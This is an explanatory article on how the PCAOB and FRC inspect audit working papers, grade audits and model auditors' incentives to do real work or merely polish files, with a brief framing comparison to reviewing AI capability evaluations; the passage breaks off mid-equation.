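# Regulatory inspection of audit working papers, and what a similar review of AI evaluators would require

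## Why regulators judge auditors by their files

Audit inspection is a public regulator's review of the work accounting firms do when they check companies' accounts. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of listed companies, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In the United Kingdom, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) inspects the audits of listed companies and other important businesses, such as banks and insurers. Inspectors at both bodies choose some finished audits, read the working papers and grade the work.

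These inspectors judge an audit by its file, without waiting to find out whether the accounts were wrong. One reason is that an auditor promises less than a correct set of accounts, even though investors want audits so that somebody catches wrong ones. Another is that when an auditor does fail, outsiders often learn of it late or not at all.

People who test AI models for dangerous capabilities have a similar problem. If they wrongly conclude that a model cannot do something, the mistake may never come to light, and a reviewer may have only the test records by which to judge their work. Auditing offers more than twenty years of experience with public inspectors whose job is to read records of this kind.

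### What the auditor signs

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside accounting firm audits them. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000*, the US standard on auditors' general duties, management is responsible for the accounts and the auditor is responsible for giving an opinion on them. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 200* (2022) likewise treats the accounts as the directors' responsibility. In a clean, or "unqualified", opinion, the auditor states that the accounts as a whole present the company's finances fairly, in all material respects, under the applicable accounting rules. An error is material if its size or nature would make it matter to a reasonable investor.

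The auditor also vouches, less visibly, for the work behind that statement. The PCAOB allows auditors to give a clean opinion only if they have followed its standards and obtained enough suitable evidence. An auditor who cannot get the evidence must decline to give an opinion or resign from the engagement (one audit of one company for one year). A clean opinion is therefore improper if the auditor lacked adequate grounds for it, even if the accounts are right.

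The opinion is based on what both regulators call "reasonable assurance". The PCAOB describes this as a high but not absolute level of assurance, and the FRC's *The revised statement of auditor's responsibilities* (2025) adds that it is not a guarantee. The US standard refers to reducing "audit risk", the risk of giving the wrong opinion on materially misstated accounts, to "an appropriately low level", but gives no percentage.

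An older US standard, the PCAOB's *AS 1001*, attributed the shortfall to the nature of audit evidence and the characteristics of fraud. Auditors test samples and have to judge managers' estimates of future events, and fraudsters forge documents and agree on their stories beforehand. The SEC's *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* reiterated in 2022 that the duty to obtain reasonable assurance nonetheless covers fraud as well as honest error. But an auditor can do everything the standards require and still sign off on false accounts, and the standards acknowledge this.

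### What goes into the file

The audit file records, on paper or electronically, which procedures the team carried out in one audit, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. According to the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230* (2025), it typically contains audit programmes, analyses, memoranda on difficult issues, letters from third parties confirming a balance, checklists and important e-mails. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, an auditor who checks every fortieth sales invoice should record the journal the invoices came from, the number of the first one and the interval, so somebody else could pull the same invoices.

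Both standards require papers that somebody outside the audit team can understand. The US standard requires enough detail for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand the procedures, their results, the evidence and the conclusions, and to tell who did the work, who reviewed it and when. The FRC's rule is nearly the same, but also covers the significant judgements the team made in reaching its conclusions. The imagined reader knows auditing and has some grasp of the company's industry, but knows nothing about this audit. The team must therefore explain, for example, why it considered twelve confirmation letters enough, but not what a confirmation letter is.

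The PCAOB discussed this rule in 2004 under the heading "Reviewability Standard" in an appendix to its *AS 1215*. The Auditing Practices Board, which then set British standards, introduced the rule for audits of periods beginning on or after 15 June 2006, according to Accountancy Age's *Rules on audit documentation get international treatment*.

Under both standards, an auditor may use an oral explanation to clarify what is in the file, but the explanation alone does not show that the team did the work. In the US, if doubts arise after the file has closed about whether the team performed a procedure, the PCAOB requires the auditor to demonstrate with other persuasive evidence that it did. An auditor who cannot do so has to treat the procedure as possibly omitted.

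Such rules would mean little if auditors could tidy the file whenever they liked, so both regulators set a date on which it closes.

| | United States (AS 1215) | United Kingdom (ISA (UK) 230) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for closing the file | 14 days after the auditor releases the report | 60 days after the date of the report |
| How long the firm keeps it | Seven years, or longer if the law says so | Ordinarily at least five years |
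| Deleting papers after closing | Forbidden | Forbidden until the retention period ends |
| Adding papers after closing | Allowed, with the date, the name of the person who prepared them and the reason | Allowed, with the reason, and with who made and reviewed the change and when |

The audit has to be complete before the report goes out. The remaining days are for assembling the file, which the FRC describes as administrative work, such as sorting, cross-referencing and discarding superseded drafts. The FRC also lets the team write up evidence that it obtained and discussed before the report date. This can make the file somewhat less reliable, because a note written in week seven about a conversation in week one is weaker evidence than a note made on the day. The FRC itself warns that late documentation is likely to be less accurate.

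The PCAOB (2024) cut the US deadline for assembling the final audit file from 45 days to 14. Board member Christina Ho pointed out that electronic papers take less time to assemble (Bramwell, *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly*). A shorter period also leaves firms less opportunity to alter a file improperly, as some have done before an inspection. The change applied to the largest firms first. Smaller firms apply it to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for a client with a calendar year-end, the first annual file under the new limit will close in early 2027. The PCAOB's *AS 1215*, as amended from 15 December 2026, keeps the same deadline and reviewability rule.

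A closed file can omit some of what the team thought. The FRC accepts that auditors cannot practicably document every matter they considered, and it lets them leave out notes of incomplete or preliminary thinking. However, a US auditor must keep significant information that conflicts with the final conclusion, along with records of disagreements inside the team, and a UK auditor must record how the team dealt with the inconsistency. Auditors can also add to a file after it closes, even in response to the inspection itself. The FRC's example of a legitimate late change is a clarification that answers an inspector's comment.

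### Process and outcome

In one hypothetical case, a furniture wholesaler has fabricated a fifth of its sales. Its auditor writes to customers to confirm what they owe, traces deliveries to signed dockets, asks about a burst of orders in December and records the answers. But the customers behind the false sales are colluding with the sales director and confirm debts that do not exist, and the dockets are good forgeries. The auditor signs the audit report. Three years later a whistleblower comes forward and the company withdraws its accounts. In a second case, the auditor of a printing firm copies last year's working papers, writes to nobody and signs the report. The accounts are correct because the firm's bookkeeper is honest and competent.

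Grading by outcome, meaning whether the opinion later proved right, would fail the wholesaler's auditor and pass the printer's. A process review would give the opposite grades because it is based only on whether the procedures and evidence met the standard. It would also be the better guide to which auditor an investor should want next year.

Researchers and regulators most often measure audit outcomes by counting restatements, which are corrections to accounts a company has already published. US practice divides these into "Big R" and "little r" restatements. In a Big R restatement, the error was material to the old accounts, and the company has to reissue them. In a little r restatement, the error was too small to matter in any earlier year but would distort the current year's accounts if the company left it alone or corrected it all at once, so the company revises the old figures when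 it next prints them for comparison. Only a Big R means that an auditor gave a clean opinion on materially wrong accounts, so a count that combines the two overstates how often this happened.

Even a count of Big R restatements says little about an individual auditor, and simple arithmetic shows why. The chance that an audit ends in a restatement is roughly

*e* × *m* × *d*

where *e* is the chance that the company's draft accounts contain a material error, *m* the chance that the auditor misses it, and *d* the chance that somebody later finds it and the company corrects it. The quality of the audit shows up in *m*. The rest depends mostly on the company, and on whoever happens to be watching it.

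In a made-up example, 5% of draft accounts contain a material error, and half of the errors that auditors miss later come to light and lead to a restatement. A careful auditor misses 10% of errors and a careless one misses 60%, so 0.25% of the careful auditor's audits end in a restatement, compared with 1.5% of the careless auditor's. Although the careless auditor misses six times as many errors, over a hundred audits they would still have a 22% chance of no restatements, and the careful auditor would have a 22% chance of at least one. Few partners sign a hundred listed-company audits in a career. If the careless auditor had safer clients, with errors in only 1% of draft accounts, their restatement rate would drop to 0.3%, close to the careful auditor's.

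*The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, a study of about 4,000 inspected US engagements from 2003 to 2012, raises the same objections. Restatements are fairly rare, they depend on someone detecting the misstatement, and they expose a poor audit only where the company's own reporting was poor to begin with. Process and outcome are related, since companies restated the accounts in 15% of the engagements that inspectors had faulted and 10% of the others, but 85% of the faulted audits had no restatement on record.

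Bad outcomes can also take years to appear. When the energy trader Enron restated its accounts in November 2001, the corrections went back to 1997. A regulator that waited for outcomes would have been judging audit work up to four years old, possibly done by people who had since moved on. In contrast, the file of a US audit is ready for an inspector two weeks after the audit report.

Investors cannot grade auditors themselves. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) describes the auditor's assurance as essentially a credence good for investors, the economist's term for something whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Only someone with access to the papers can tell the wholesaler's auditor from the printer's.

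Grading by process has drawbacks too. The inspector sees mainly what the team wrote down, so a careful auditor who documents too little can fail, and an auditor who learns what inspectors like to read can produce more of it. Gipper and colleagues note that the PCAOB is often criticized for inspections that create more documentation and work for auditors without significantly improving audits or accounts.

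### From peer review to public inspection

Before 2002, American accounting firms inspected each other through a peer review programme that their professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, had started in the 1970s. Even large firms were reviewed only once every three years, and the profession paid for the reviews. Critics complained of weak enforcement and doubted that the reviewers were independent enough, as Gipper and colleagues recount.

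Enron collapsed at the end of 2001, and in June 2002 the telecoms company WorldCom admitted that it had booked billions of dollars of running costs as investments. Arthur Andersen, one of the five biggest accounting firms, had audited both. That summer Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB. The PCAOB registers audit firms, inspects and disciplines them, and sets auditing standards (SEC, 2026). Listed companies provide most of its money.

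Gipper and colleagues treat it as an open empirical question whether a public body oversees auditors better than the profession does. Peer reviewers knew the work but had reasons to go easy on each other, while public regulators can run short of money or give in to political pressure.

The PCAOB's first inspections began in June 2003 and covered only the Big Four: Deloitte & Touche, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers. The firms took part voluntarily, because official registration had not yet started. Inspectors followed all the steps of a full inspection but looked at fewer engagements, because the PCAOB was still hiring. They criticised aspects of the quality controls at all four firms. Full inspections followed in 2004, every year for firms that audit more than 100 listed companies and at least every three years for the rest.

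In the UK, the accountancy institutes had monitored their own members' audits since the early 1990s. The government reviewed that arrangement after the American scandals, and in 2004 a new Audit Inspection Unit within the FRC took over the audits of listed and other major companies. The unit published its first report in 2005 and was later renamed Audit Quality Review. The institutes kept the smaller audits, and their reviewers still find basic faults. *Audit file assembly* (2024), a notice from the institute for England and Wales (ICAEW), reported weaknesses in how firms close their files and reminded them of the 60-day limit.

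Individual audit files may soon matter somewhat less in US inspections. The PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, has outlined a new inspection programme, as Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*. According to Vien, in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*, he wants inspectors to spend less effort on individual files and more on each firm's quality management system, which is the firm's own arrangements for keeping its audits up to standard.

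## How inspectors choose, read and grade a file

A PCAOB inspection in 2026 still starts with a list of finished audits, whatever happens to the new US programme. The threshold for yearly inspection is still 100 listed clients. The PCAOB warns in its 2026 procedures that its inspectors do not try to review all of a firm's audits, or to find every fault in those they review.

### Selection, fieldwork and the firm's reply

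The firm has no say in which audits the inspectors review. They choose most of them because they see a heightened risk that the accounts contain a material misstatement. According to the PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections*, they also consider economic trends, the company's market value, developments in its industry, who did the audit and how earlier inspections went. They choose the rest at random, so a partner with a low-risk client can still be inspected.

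A firm's results therefore do not describe its average audit. The Center for Audit Quality, which speaks for US audit firms, made this point in its *Guide to PCAOB Inspections* (2021). Audit firms have an obvious reason to stress it, but it follows from how inspectors choose files.

Within each audit, the inspectors select a few areas, favouring those that are complex, that matter a lot to the accounts or in which auditors repeatedly fall short. Common choices are revenue, estimates such as a bank's allowance for bad loans, and the auditor's work on internal controls, which are the company's own safeguards against errors in its accounts. Many larger US companies need a separate audit opinion on whether those controls work.

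Fieldwork on one audit usually takes about a week. The inspectors read the working papers for the areas they have chosen and interview the people who did the work. An interview can help the audit team, for instance by leading the inspectors to a paper they had missed, but it cannot make up for missing documentation.

If something still looks wrong, the inspectors discuss it with the firm and may read more papers. If that does not settle the matter, they describe the problem in a "comment form", and the firm can reply in writing. The PCAOB then decides whether to include the problem in its report. The firm has 30 days to contest the draft report, and the PCAOB can revise it in response. A firm that still disagrees with the final version can ask the SEC to review it.

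Inspectors work from the papers the auditor kept and what the company has published, with no direct access to the company's managers or books. An inspector reading the file on the furniture wholesaler, for example, would see the signed confirmations and delivery dockets but could not check the wholesaler's own records to see whether the sales were real. So when inspectors find that an auditor had too little evidence, they often cannot tell whether the accounts are wrong.

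A finding is not a disciplinary ruling and does not establish legal liability. Inspectors can refer serious matters to the PCAOB's enforcement division or to the SEC, which then has to make its own case.

### What the PCAOB publishes

The inspection report keeps faults in individual audits apart from criticisms of the firm as a whole.

| Part of the report | What it contains | Does the public see it? |
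|---|---|---|
| I.A | Audits in which the firm lacked sufficient appropriate evidence for its opinion on the accounts or the internal controls when it issued that opinion | Yes, without the company's name |
| I.B | Other breaches of PCAOB standards or rules | Yes |
| I.C | Apparent breaches of the rules on auditors' independence, including some that the firm itself reported | Yes |
| II | Criticisms of the firm's quality control system, or potential defects in it | Only if the firm fails to deal with them within 12 months |

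Part I.A concerns the evidence the firm had when it issued its opinion. A deficiency therefore stays in the report even if the firm does the missing work after the inspection and finds that the accounts were right. If the firm instead finds an error, it may have to tell the company to correct its accounts, and may have to stop investors relying on the old audit report.

The PCAOB's report refers to each company by a letter, such as "Issuer A", and gives its industry unless that would identify the company.

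Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a Part II criticism of a firm's quality controls never becomes public if the firm addresses it to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months of the report's date. The PCAOB can publish any criticism that the firm fails to address in that time, although the firm may first ask the SEC to review the decision.

This gives the firm a reason to act. It cannot redo the original audit on time, but it can avoid bad publicity by changing its training or how it pays partners. Firms may also be more open with inspectors about their weaknesses if they can fix them in private.

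Under this arrangement, investors and the companies that hire auditors learn of criticisms of a firm's system late or never. If an auditor signs an opinion in February 2026, inspectors read the file that summer and the report comes out in spring 2027, the public could not see a criticism in Part II before spring 2028, about two years after the opinion. If nothing appears then, outsiders still cannot tell whether the firm fixed a serious problem or never had one. The deficient audits in Part I.A do not settle this either, since the PCAOB warns readers not to assume from any number of them that it has also criticised the firm's system.

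### An FRC inspection

The FRC inspects the twelve largest UK audit firms every year. It visits the other firms in its remit at least once every three or six years, depending on their clients. In the 2025/26 cycle it inspected 116 audits, 103 of them at the six largest firms, according to its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026).

When choosing audits to inspect, the FRC's inspectors consider how much a company matters to the market and how risky they judge it to be, and they give extra attention to industries the FRC has named as priorities. In 2025/26 they also sampled lower-risk audits at the six largest firms to get a more representative picture. They found no significant difference in quality between the higher-risk and lower-risk audits, which is plausible because a risky client does not make its auditor careless.

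As in the US, the inspectors read only parts of the file. In 2025/26 they most often looked at revenue and the impairment of assets. On every inspection that year, they also reviewed the audit team's planning, its risk assessment and what it told the company's audit committee, the board committee that oversees the auditor. The inspectors ask whether the evidence was good enough and whether the auditor's main judgements were appropriate. They do not work through a checklist or test compliance with every requirement, according to the FRC's *Audit Quality Review (overview)* (2023). They discuss possible faults with the partner and senior members of the team.

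The FRC sorts the faults it reports into "key findings" and "other findings", and bases the grade on this division. Key findings concern the sufficiency or quality of the evidence, an important audit judgement or another substantive matter, such as the auditor's independence. Other findings are less serious, but the FRC still wants the firm to commit to specific action on them in future audits.

| Grade | What the inspectors found | What follows |
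|---|---|---|
| 1. Good | Nothing significant enough to report as a finding | The firm has no findings to address |
| 2. Limited improvements required | Other findings only, however many | The firm proposes an action for each finding |
| 3. Improvements required | At least one key finding | The firm proposes actions. The FRC may also require remedial work or a fresh look at the audit opinion, and it considers enforcement |
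| 4. Significant improvements required | Significant concerns about evidence, key judgements or another substantive matter | The same steps as for grade 3 |

A file with ten "other" findings still gets a grade 2, while a file with one "key" finding gets a grade 3 at best. Inspectors and partners are therefore likely to argue mostly about whether a fault is "key". The difference between grades 3 and 4 depends on severity, and a grade 4 brings no additional formal powers. Even a grade 4 does not necessarily mean that the auditor gave the wrong opinion or that the accounts were wrong.

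The FRC sends a confidential report on each audit it inspects to the firm and to the chair of the company's audit committee. The committee, which oversees the auditor on the company's behalf, therefore learns what the inspectors thought of the work, including anything they considered good practice.

### How inspectors read an impairment test

Impairment shows what inspectors look for, because the auditor has to judge a number that nobody can look up. When one company buys another, it usually pays more than the separate assets are worth, and it records the excess as goodwill. If the business later turns out to be worth less than the figure in the books, the company must write the figure down, which is called an impairment charge. Managers seldom want to take this charge, and they build the model used to determine whether it is needed.

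In a made-up example, a hotel group carries a chain of seaside hotels in its books at £100 million, including goodwill. Managers expect the chain to bring in £8 million of cash next year, and they expect that amount to grow by 2% a year for ever. They discount future cash at 9.5% a year to allow for risk and for the wait. With steady growth, the value of the chain is

*V* = *C* / (*r* − *g*)

where *C* is next year's cash, *r* the discount rate and *g* the growth rate. This gives £8 million / 0.075, or about £106.7 million. The chain is worth £6.7 million more than its figure in the books, a margin that accountants call headroom, so the group records no impairment.

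But the headroom is zero if the forecast assumes perpetual growth of 1.5%, and at 1% the value falls to £94.1 million and the group has to write off £5.9 million.

The inspector wants to see how the team tested that forecast. The FRC's *Audit Quality Review*, a report on findings from two inspection cycles, calls on auditors to check that the model works and to challenge its assumptions, including sales growth, profit margins, the long-term growth rate and the discount rate. The team should also examine the company's sensitivity analysis, which shows how the value changes when the assumptions do.

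In the hotel group's file, good working papers might compare the managers' last three forecasts with what the hotels actually earned, and the 2% growth rate with outside data on seaside tourism. They would include a recalculation of the model and show the result at 1% growth. They would also record how the managers responded when the team raised this with them, and why the team accepted or rejected the response. A poor file might contain a copy of the model and a memo recording that the team discussed the growth rate with management and considers it reasonable. The inspector could not tell from that file whether the discussion was thorough.

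Most of the FRC's examples of key findings are failures of this kind. Some teams did not challenge short-term cash flows, long-term growth rates or costs. Others missed material errors in the model, or did not properly assess whether it allowed for the risk that the forecast was wrong. In one case, a valuation expert's report did not give the team enough information to test the assumptions. In another, the team did not check sales forecasts against outside market data when it considered whether a parent company's investments in its subsidiaries were still worth their recorded value.

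Inspectors can fault an audit team even when it has identified the risk. An anonymised case that the FRC published with the report concerns the goodwill of a single business unit. The audit team had identified this goodwill as a significant risk and a "key audit matter", one of the issues an auditor describes in its public report.

The FRC sets no numerical threshold for a key finding, so inspectors judge how much a weakness matters. If the hotel group's auditor accepted the 2% on the managers' word, this would probably be a key finding, because a slightly lower figure would lead to a write-down. If the chain were instead in the books at £60 million, the group would need a write-down only if the chain's cash shrank by nearly 4% a year for ever. The same thin memo would then matter much less, and an inspector could reasonably class it as an "other finding" or leave it out.

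In the 2025/26 cycle, the FRC had findings on impairment in 49% of the inspections that covered it, and 11 of the 28 findings were key. The FRC also reported good work by auditors who built their own valuation models or visited sites, and by some whose challenges led managers to change the impairment charge.

### A yes-or-no finding and a four-step grade

A PCAOB inspector looking at the hotel group's file would have to decide whether the firm had enough evidence when it signed. If not, the audit goes into Part I.A. The deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits with at least one Part I.A deficiency, so an audit counts the same whether the team did too little work on one assumption or on nearly everything. But the PCAOB also identifies the audits in which the opinion itself was wrong and describes the faults in each audit, so readers who go through the descriptions can form a view of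 how bad the faults were.

The FRC's grades show severity directly, but outsiders cannot check them because the reports behind them are confidential. The two regulators also withhold different information.

| | PCAOB | FRC |
|---|---|---|
| Result for one audit | Part I.A deficiency or none | One of four grades |
| What the public learns about that audit | What the deficiencies were, without the company's name | That the inspection took place, from a list of inspected audits, without the grade |
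| What the public learns about the firm's quality system | Criticisms that the firm failed to address within 12 months | Summaries of findings at each of the six largest firms |

The UK is much more open about quality systems, at least for large firms. In July 2026, the FRC reported that EY had taken steps to deal with severe deficiencies in its handling of whistleblowing and of the rotation rules, which limit how long auditors can stay with a client. Under US law, such criticisms would go in Part II and would stay private if the firm fixed the problems in time. The FRC gives the next six firms the details of their system findings privately.

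Comparing the two countries' headline figures can mislead. A US audit can fail on internal controls even if the evidence for the accounts was sound. In the UK, the FRC's examples of key findings include files that the firm closed after the 60-day limit. In the US, a late file with otherwise adequate evidence would more naturally go in Part I.B, which is outside the deficiency rate.

### From files to firms' systems

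Both regulators now want to rely less on grading individual audits and more on inspecting the system that produces them. This system covers how a firm trains and supervises its staff, which clients it accepts, how it rewards partners and how it checks its own files.

US inspectors have always had to look at a firm's quality control system. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, as reproduced in Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019), requires the PCAOB to evaluate that system and to review selected audits. Inspectors interview the firm's leaders, may read partners' personnel files and look at what the firm did about earlier problems. They may also review an audit that the firm's internal inspectors have already reviewed and compare the results. The PCAOB can therefore shift its effort towards quality control systems under the existing law, but it cannot stop reading audit files altogether.

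The rules for those systems are changing too. In May 2024, the PCAOB adopted a new standard, QC 1000, to apply from December 2025. In August 2025, the PCAOB (2025) postponed it to 15 December 2026. It amended the standard in September 2026 without moving the date, and the SEC gave its final approval in early November, as CPA Practice Advisor (2026) reported. Firms will have to evaluate their systems every year. The amendments, which the PCAOB said simplify the documentation rules, let firms choose the evaluation date and keep the records for five years instead of seven.

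British firms already work under a similar standard, ISQM (UK) 1. It requires each firm to set objectives for the quality of its audits, work out what could prevent it from meeting them and respond to those risks. The firm must then monitor whether its responses work, fix any that don't and judge the whole system once a year.

The FRC's *An evolved audit supervision approach* (March 2026) puts these systems at the centre of inspection. The FRC began phasing in the change at the twelve largest firms in April. It will grade fewer files at firms that consistently produce good audits. It has also dropped its aim of inspecting the audits of the FTSE 350, the largest companies on the London market, over five years.

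The FRC will continue its graded inspections but is adding ungraded reviews. In some, inspectors return to a fault they found earlier, and in others they examine one topic across several files. The FRC also plans "corroboratory" inspections to test whether it can trust a firm's own internal reviews.

The PCAOB is at an earlier stage. In May 2026, it set up an Inspections Modernization Council of outsiders who know the capital markets and PCAOB inspections. In July and August, the council discussed technology, reporting, how firms remedy faults, and an inspection approach informed by quality control (PCAOB, 2026). The PCAOB's *Draft 2026-2030 Strategic Plan Goals and Objectives* (2026), issued in July, included an objective to focus inspections on firms' quality control systems. Another objective was to make inspection reports clearer (Soyoung Ho, *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026-2030,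 seeks public feedback*, 2026). The board approved its strategic plan on 19 November (PCAOB, *All Updates and News Releases*, 2026).

One argument for the change is that a file inspection examines only part of one finished audit, while a weakness in a firm's training or supervision can affect hundreds of audits that no inspector will open. The FRC's July review supports this with a list of common causes of poor audits, such as teams relying too heavily on the previous year's approach or bringing in senior reviewers and specialists too late to challenge the work properly. A firm can address these habits across all its teams, whereas a finding on one file may change only the next audit of that company.

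In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan*, a board member also linked the new focus to a wider effort to deliver more value for less money.

The profession likes the idea. The Center for Audit Quality's *Comment Letter on PCAOB Strategic Priorities* (2026) asked the PCAOB to take firms' quality control systems under QC 1000 into account when designing inspections, and to concentrate its reports on material matters. In Britain, the professional bodies wanted less emphasis on grades and more on learning. Audit firms told the FRC that they worried about their reputations and about the press misreading published results. The change would spare its supporters some embarrassment, though that doesn't make their argument wrong. Others agreed, including the center's advisory council on audit committees, which argued in the center's *ACC Comment Letter on PCAOB Strategic Priorities*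 (2026) for inspections that focus more on risk and quality control.

People who rely on audits were more cautious. In the FRC's consultation, they stressed the value of file inspections as independent assurance and asked for more explicit indicators for comparing firms. Reviews without grades will not help them much with that comparison. Smaller audit firms feared that they would bear more of the burden if inspectors did less at the largest firms. City AM's *Regulator unveils major overhaul to its audit supervision* described the British change as a move from "policing" to "partnership", and noted that it followed the government's decision to scrap a bill that would have replaced the FRC.

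A more basic objection is that a firm can have a good system on paper and still do poor audits. The FRC's results give this some support. It reported in July 2026 that the largest firms' progress on their systems did not always lead to consistently good audits. It reported no findings on KPMG's system, but it did report findings on how KPMG's teams audited impairment. At BDO, by contrast, it found faults in four areas of the system, and only half of the audits it inspected there earned one of the top two grades. So few firms provide only thin evidence, but it suggests that a system review can identify a firm with widespread problems, and that inspectors still need the files to know what happened in a particular audit.

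Corroboratory inspections are meant to meet this objection, but how well they do so depends on how many files the inspectors reread. Suppose inspectors randomly select ten audits that a firm's internal reviewers passed, and agree with the firm on all ten. If the reviewers had wrongly passed 26% of the audits, the inspectors would have about a 5% chance of drawing ten sound ones. Ten agreements cannot rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that about a quarter of the firm's passes are wrong. With thirty agreements, the highest error rate that cannot be ruled out falls to about 10%. Thirty files per firm may be a lot for a regulator that plans to read fewer files.

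The PCAOB has also dropped a requirement that the largest firms appoint someone from outside the firm to exercise independent judgement on their quality control systems. The requirement was in the 2024 version of QC 1000, and the September 2026 amendments removed it after audit firms objected to the cost and practicality of some provisions, as Soyoung Ho reported in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB finalizes simplified quality control amendments*, the same amendments prepare for inspections that focus more on quality control. PCAOB inspectors would then rely more on these systems, with no outside appointee at each large firm to question them between visits.

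## Theory of what file inspection rewards

Inspectors open only a small share of audits. Inspection can therefore improve the rest only if auditors work harder because an inspector might read the file. Economists treat this as a problem of deterrence, much like tax inspections or speed cameras. An auditor who cares only about money will do a piece of work if

*w* < *i* × *n* × *f*

where *w* is the cost of the work, *i* the chance that inspectors choose the audit, *n* the chance that they notice the work is missing, and *f* what a finding would cost the auditor in lost clients, lower pay and remedial work. The condition ignores professional pride and assumes that auditors know the odds, but it helps to show what can go wrong.

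### Doing the work or polishing the file

In a hypothetical audit, properly testing a company's stock of spare parts would cost the audit firm $40,000. The audit has a 5% chance of being inspected, an inspector would notice the missing test 60% of the time, and a finding would cost the firm $2 million. Skipping the test would cost the firm 5% × 60% × $2 million, or $60,000 on average, so the firm does the test.

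Suppose the firm could instead spend $8,000 on better paperwork. The team updates last year's template, cross-references it and adds a memo on why it considered the stock low-risk. This cuts the chance that an inspector notices the gap to 20%. Skipping the test now costs $8,000 for the paperwork plus an expected $20,000 for findings. The $28,000 total is less than the cost of doing the test, so the firm skips it.

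Each of the changes below would make the real work the cheaper choice again, if the other figures stayed the same.

| | In the example | Change that restores the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection | 5% | Above 8% |
| Chance that an inspector sees through the polished file | 20% | Above 32% |
| Cost of a finding | $2 million | Above $3.2 million |
| Cost of the polish | $8,000 | Above $20,000 |
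| Cost of the work | $40,000 | Below $28,000 |

The table omits the original 60% chance that inspectors notice missing work in an untidy file because changing it would not help. Even if they always noticed, the firm could still polish the file for $28,000.

More frequent inspection can also achieve little. With these figures, the firm skips the test and leaves the file untidy if the chance of inspection is below 1%. Between 1% and 8%, it still skips the test but polishes the file, and it does the test only above 8%. A regulator that raised the rate from 2% to 7% would pay for more than three times as many inspections and get no additional testing. If the firm could not polish the file, it would start doing the test at about 3.3%.

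Lawsuits could also restore the incentive. The firm would do the stock test if skipping it added more than $12,000 to its expected losses from lawsuits over inaccurate accounts. Inspectors' mistakes weaken the incentive. If inspectors wrongly faulted the test 10% of the time when the team had done it, honest work would cost an expected $50,000, making cheating more attractive by comparison.

When a firm can polish its files, the condition for real work becomes

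*w* < *k* + *i* × *n*′ × *f*

where *k* is the cost of the polish and *n*′ the chance that an inspector sees through it. If the polish fooled every inspector, *n*′ would be zero, and the firm would do the work only if faking the file cost more. So inspection raises real effort only so far as the file is harder to fake than the work is to do.

Some parts of an audit file are much harder to fake than others. An inspector can use the papers from the hotel group's impairment test to recalculate the value of the hotels at 1% growth. But a memo claiming that the team challenged the managers' forecast takes an hour to write whether or not the team did so. Interviews help a little, since people may struggle to describe a discussion they never had.

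### More inspections or more thorough ones

The closest formal model of this problem is about pollution. *Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous* (Heyes, 1994) considers a firm that can spend money on preventing illegal discharges or on making them harder to find. A factory might build "sanitised areas", clean but useless parts of the plant for inspectors to look at, or buy more land so that inspectors with sensors have to stand further away.

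The firm in the model minimises the sum of its spending on prevention, its spending on concealment, and the expected fine. The expected fine is the product of the chance of a discharge, the chance of inspection, the chance that an inspection leads to a penalty, and the size of the fine. Prevention reduces the chance of a discharge, and concealment reduces the chance that an inspection leads to a penalty.

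More thorough inspections always increase prevention in this model, because they make concealment less effective. More frequent inspections and bigger fines can raise or lower prevention. They give the firm a reason to prevent discharges, but they also make concealment more valuable, and a firm that hides its discharges well has less reason to prevent them. Prevention falls if each extra pound spent on concealment cuts the remaining chance of a penalty by a larger proportion than the pound before. Heyes concluded that regulators should favour fewer, more thorough inspections where firms have a lot of control over how easy they are to inspect.

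The result depends on more thorough inspection making concealment less effective, which is not guaranteed in auditing. Asking a junior member of the team how she counted the spare parts probably makes an inspector harder to fool, but spending an extra day reading the same memos may not.

Heyes also assumed that firms can change their prevention efforts immediately but need time to change how easy they are to inspect. If so, more frequent inspections may work well at first and less well later. Audit firms can rewrite a template faster than a factory can replace its machinery, but they may need a few rounds of inspection to learn which templates satisfy inspectors.

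### Strict standards and professional judgement

Inspectors compare a file with a standard, and a stricter standard raises the cost of the required work. In the example without polish, the firm does the stock test when it costs $40,000. If a stricter standard raised that cost to $70,000, the firm would skip the test and accept the expected $60,000 cost of findings.

*Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth* (Dye, 1993) modelled a similar problem with lawsuits in place of inspectors. According to the summary in *Auditing Standards, Professional Judgement, and Audit Quality* (Gao and Zhang, 2017), auditors in Dye's model can either meet the standard, which protects them completely from liability, or do less and risk having to pay. If the standard is so high that it is too expensive to meet, they reduce their work. This result depends on the sharp difference in liability between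 auditors who meet the standard and those who fall just short.

PCAOB inspection does not offer that complete protection, but its deficiency rate has a similar cutoff. An auditor whose file has ten serious gaps does not improve the rate by closing nine of them. Under the FRC's system, the auditor has some reason to close them because grades 3 and 4 are separate.

The pressure may be greatest on auditors with little skill. In the model in *Auditors' skill, auditing standards, litigation, and audit quality*, a stricter standard leads some of them to do worse audits.

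Gao and Zhang assume a penalty large enough to make every auditor comply, so their model has no fake files. Some auditors would escape liability for a bad audit and would do no work without a minimum standard. Others expect to pay if they miss something and would choose a sensible amount of work on their own. The standard makes the first group do more, but it also makes the second group do more than their judgement calls for when a client is low-risk.

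In the short run, stricter standards improve audits in this model, though the extra work may cost more than it is worth. In the long run, auditors can also change how much they invest in expertise. Expertise in the model means the ability to tell risky clients from safe ones, and it is worth less if the standard dictates the same work for both. Auditors therefore acquire less of it. Gao and Zhang split the effect of a stricter standard *Q* on audit quality *A* into two parts:

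d*A*/d*Q* = ∂*A*/∂*Q* + (∂*A*/∂*e*) × (d*e*/d*Q*)

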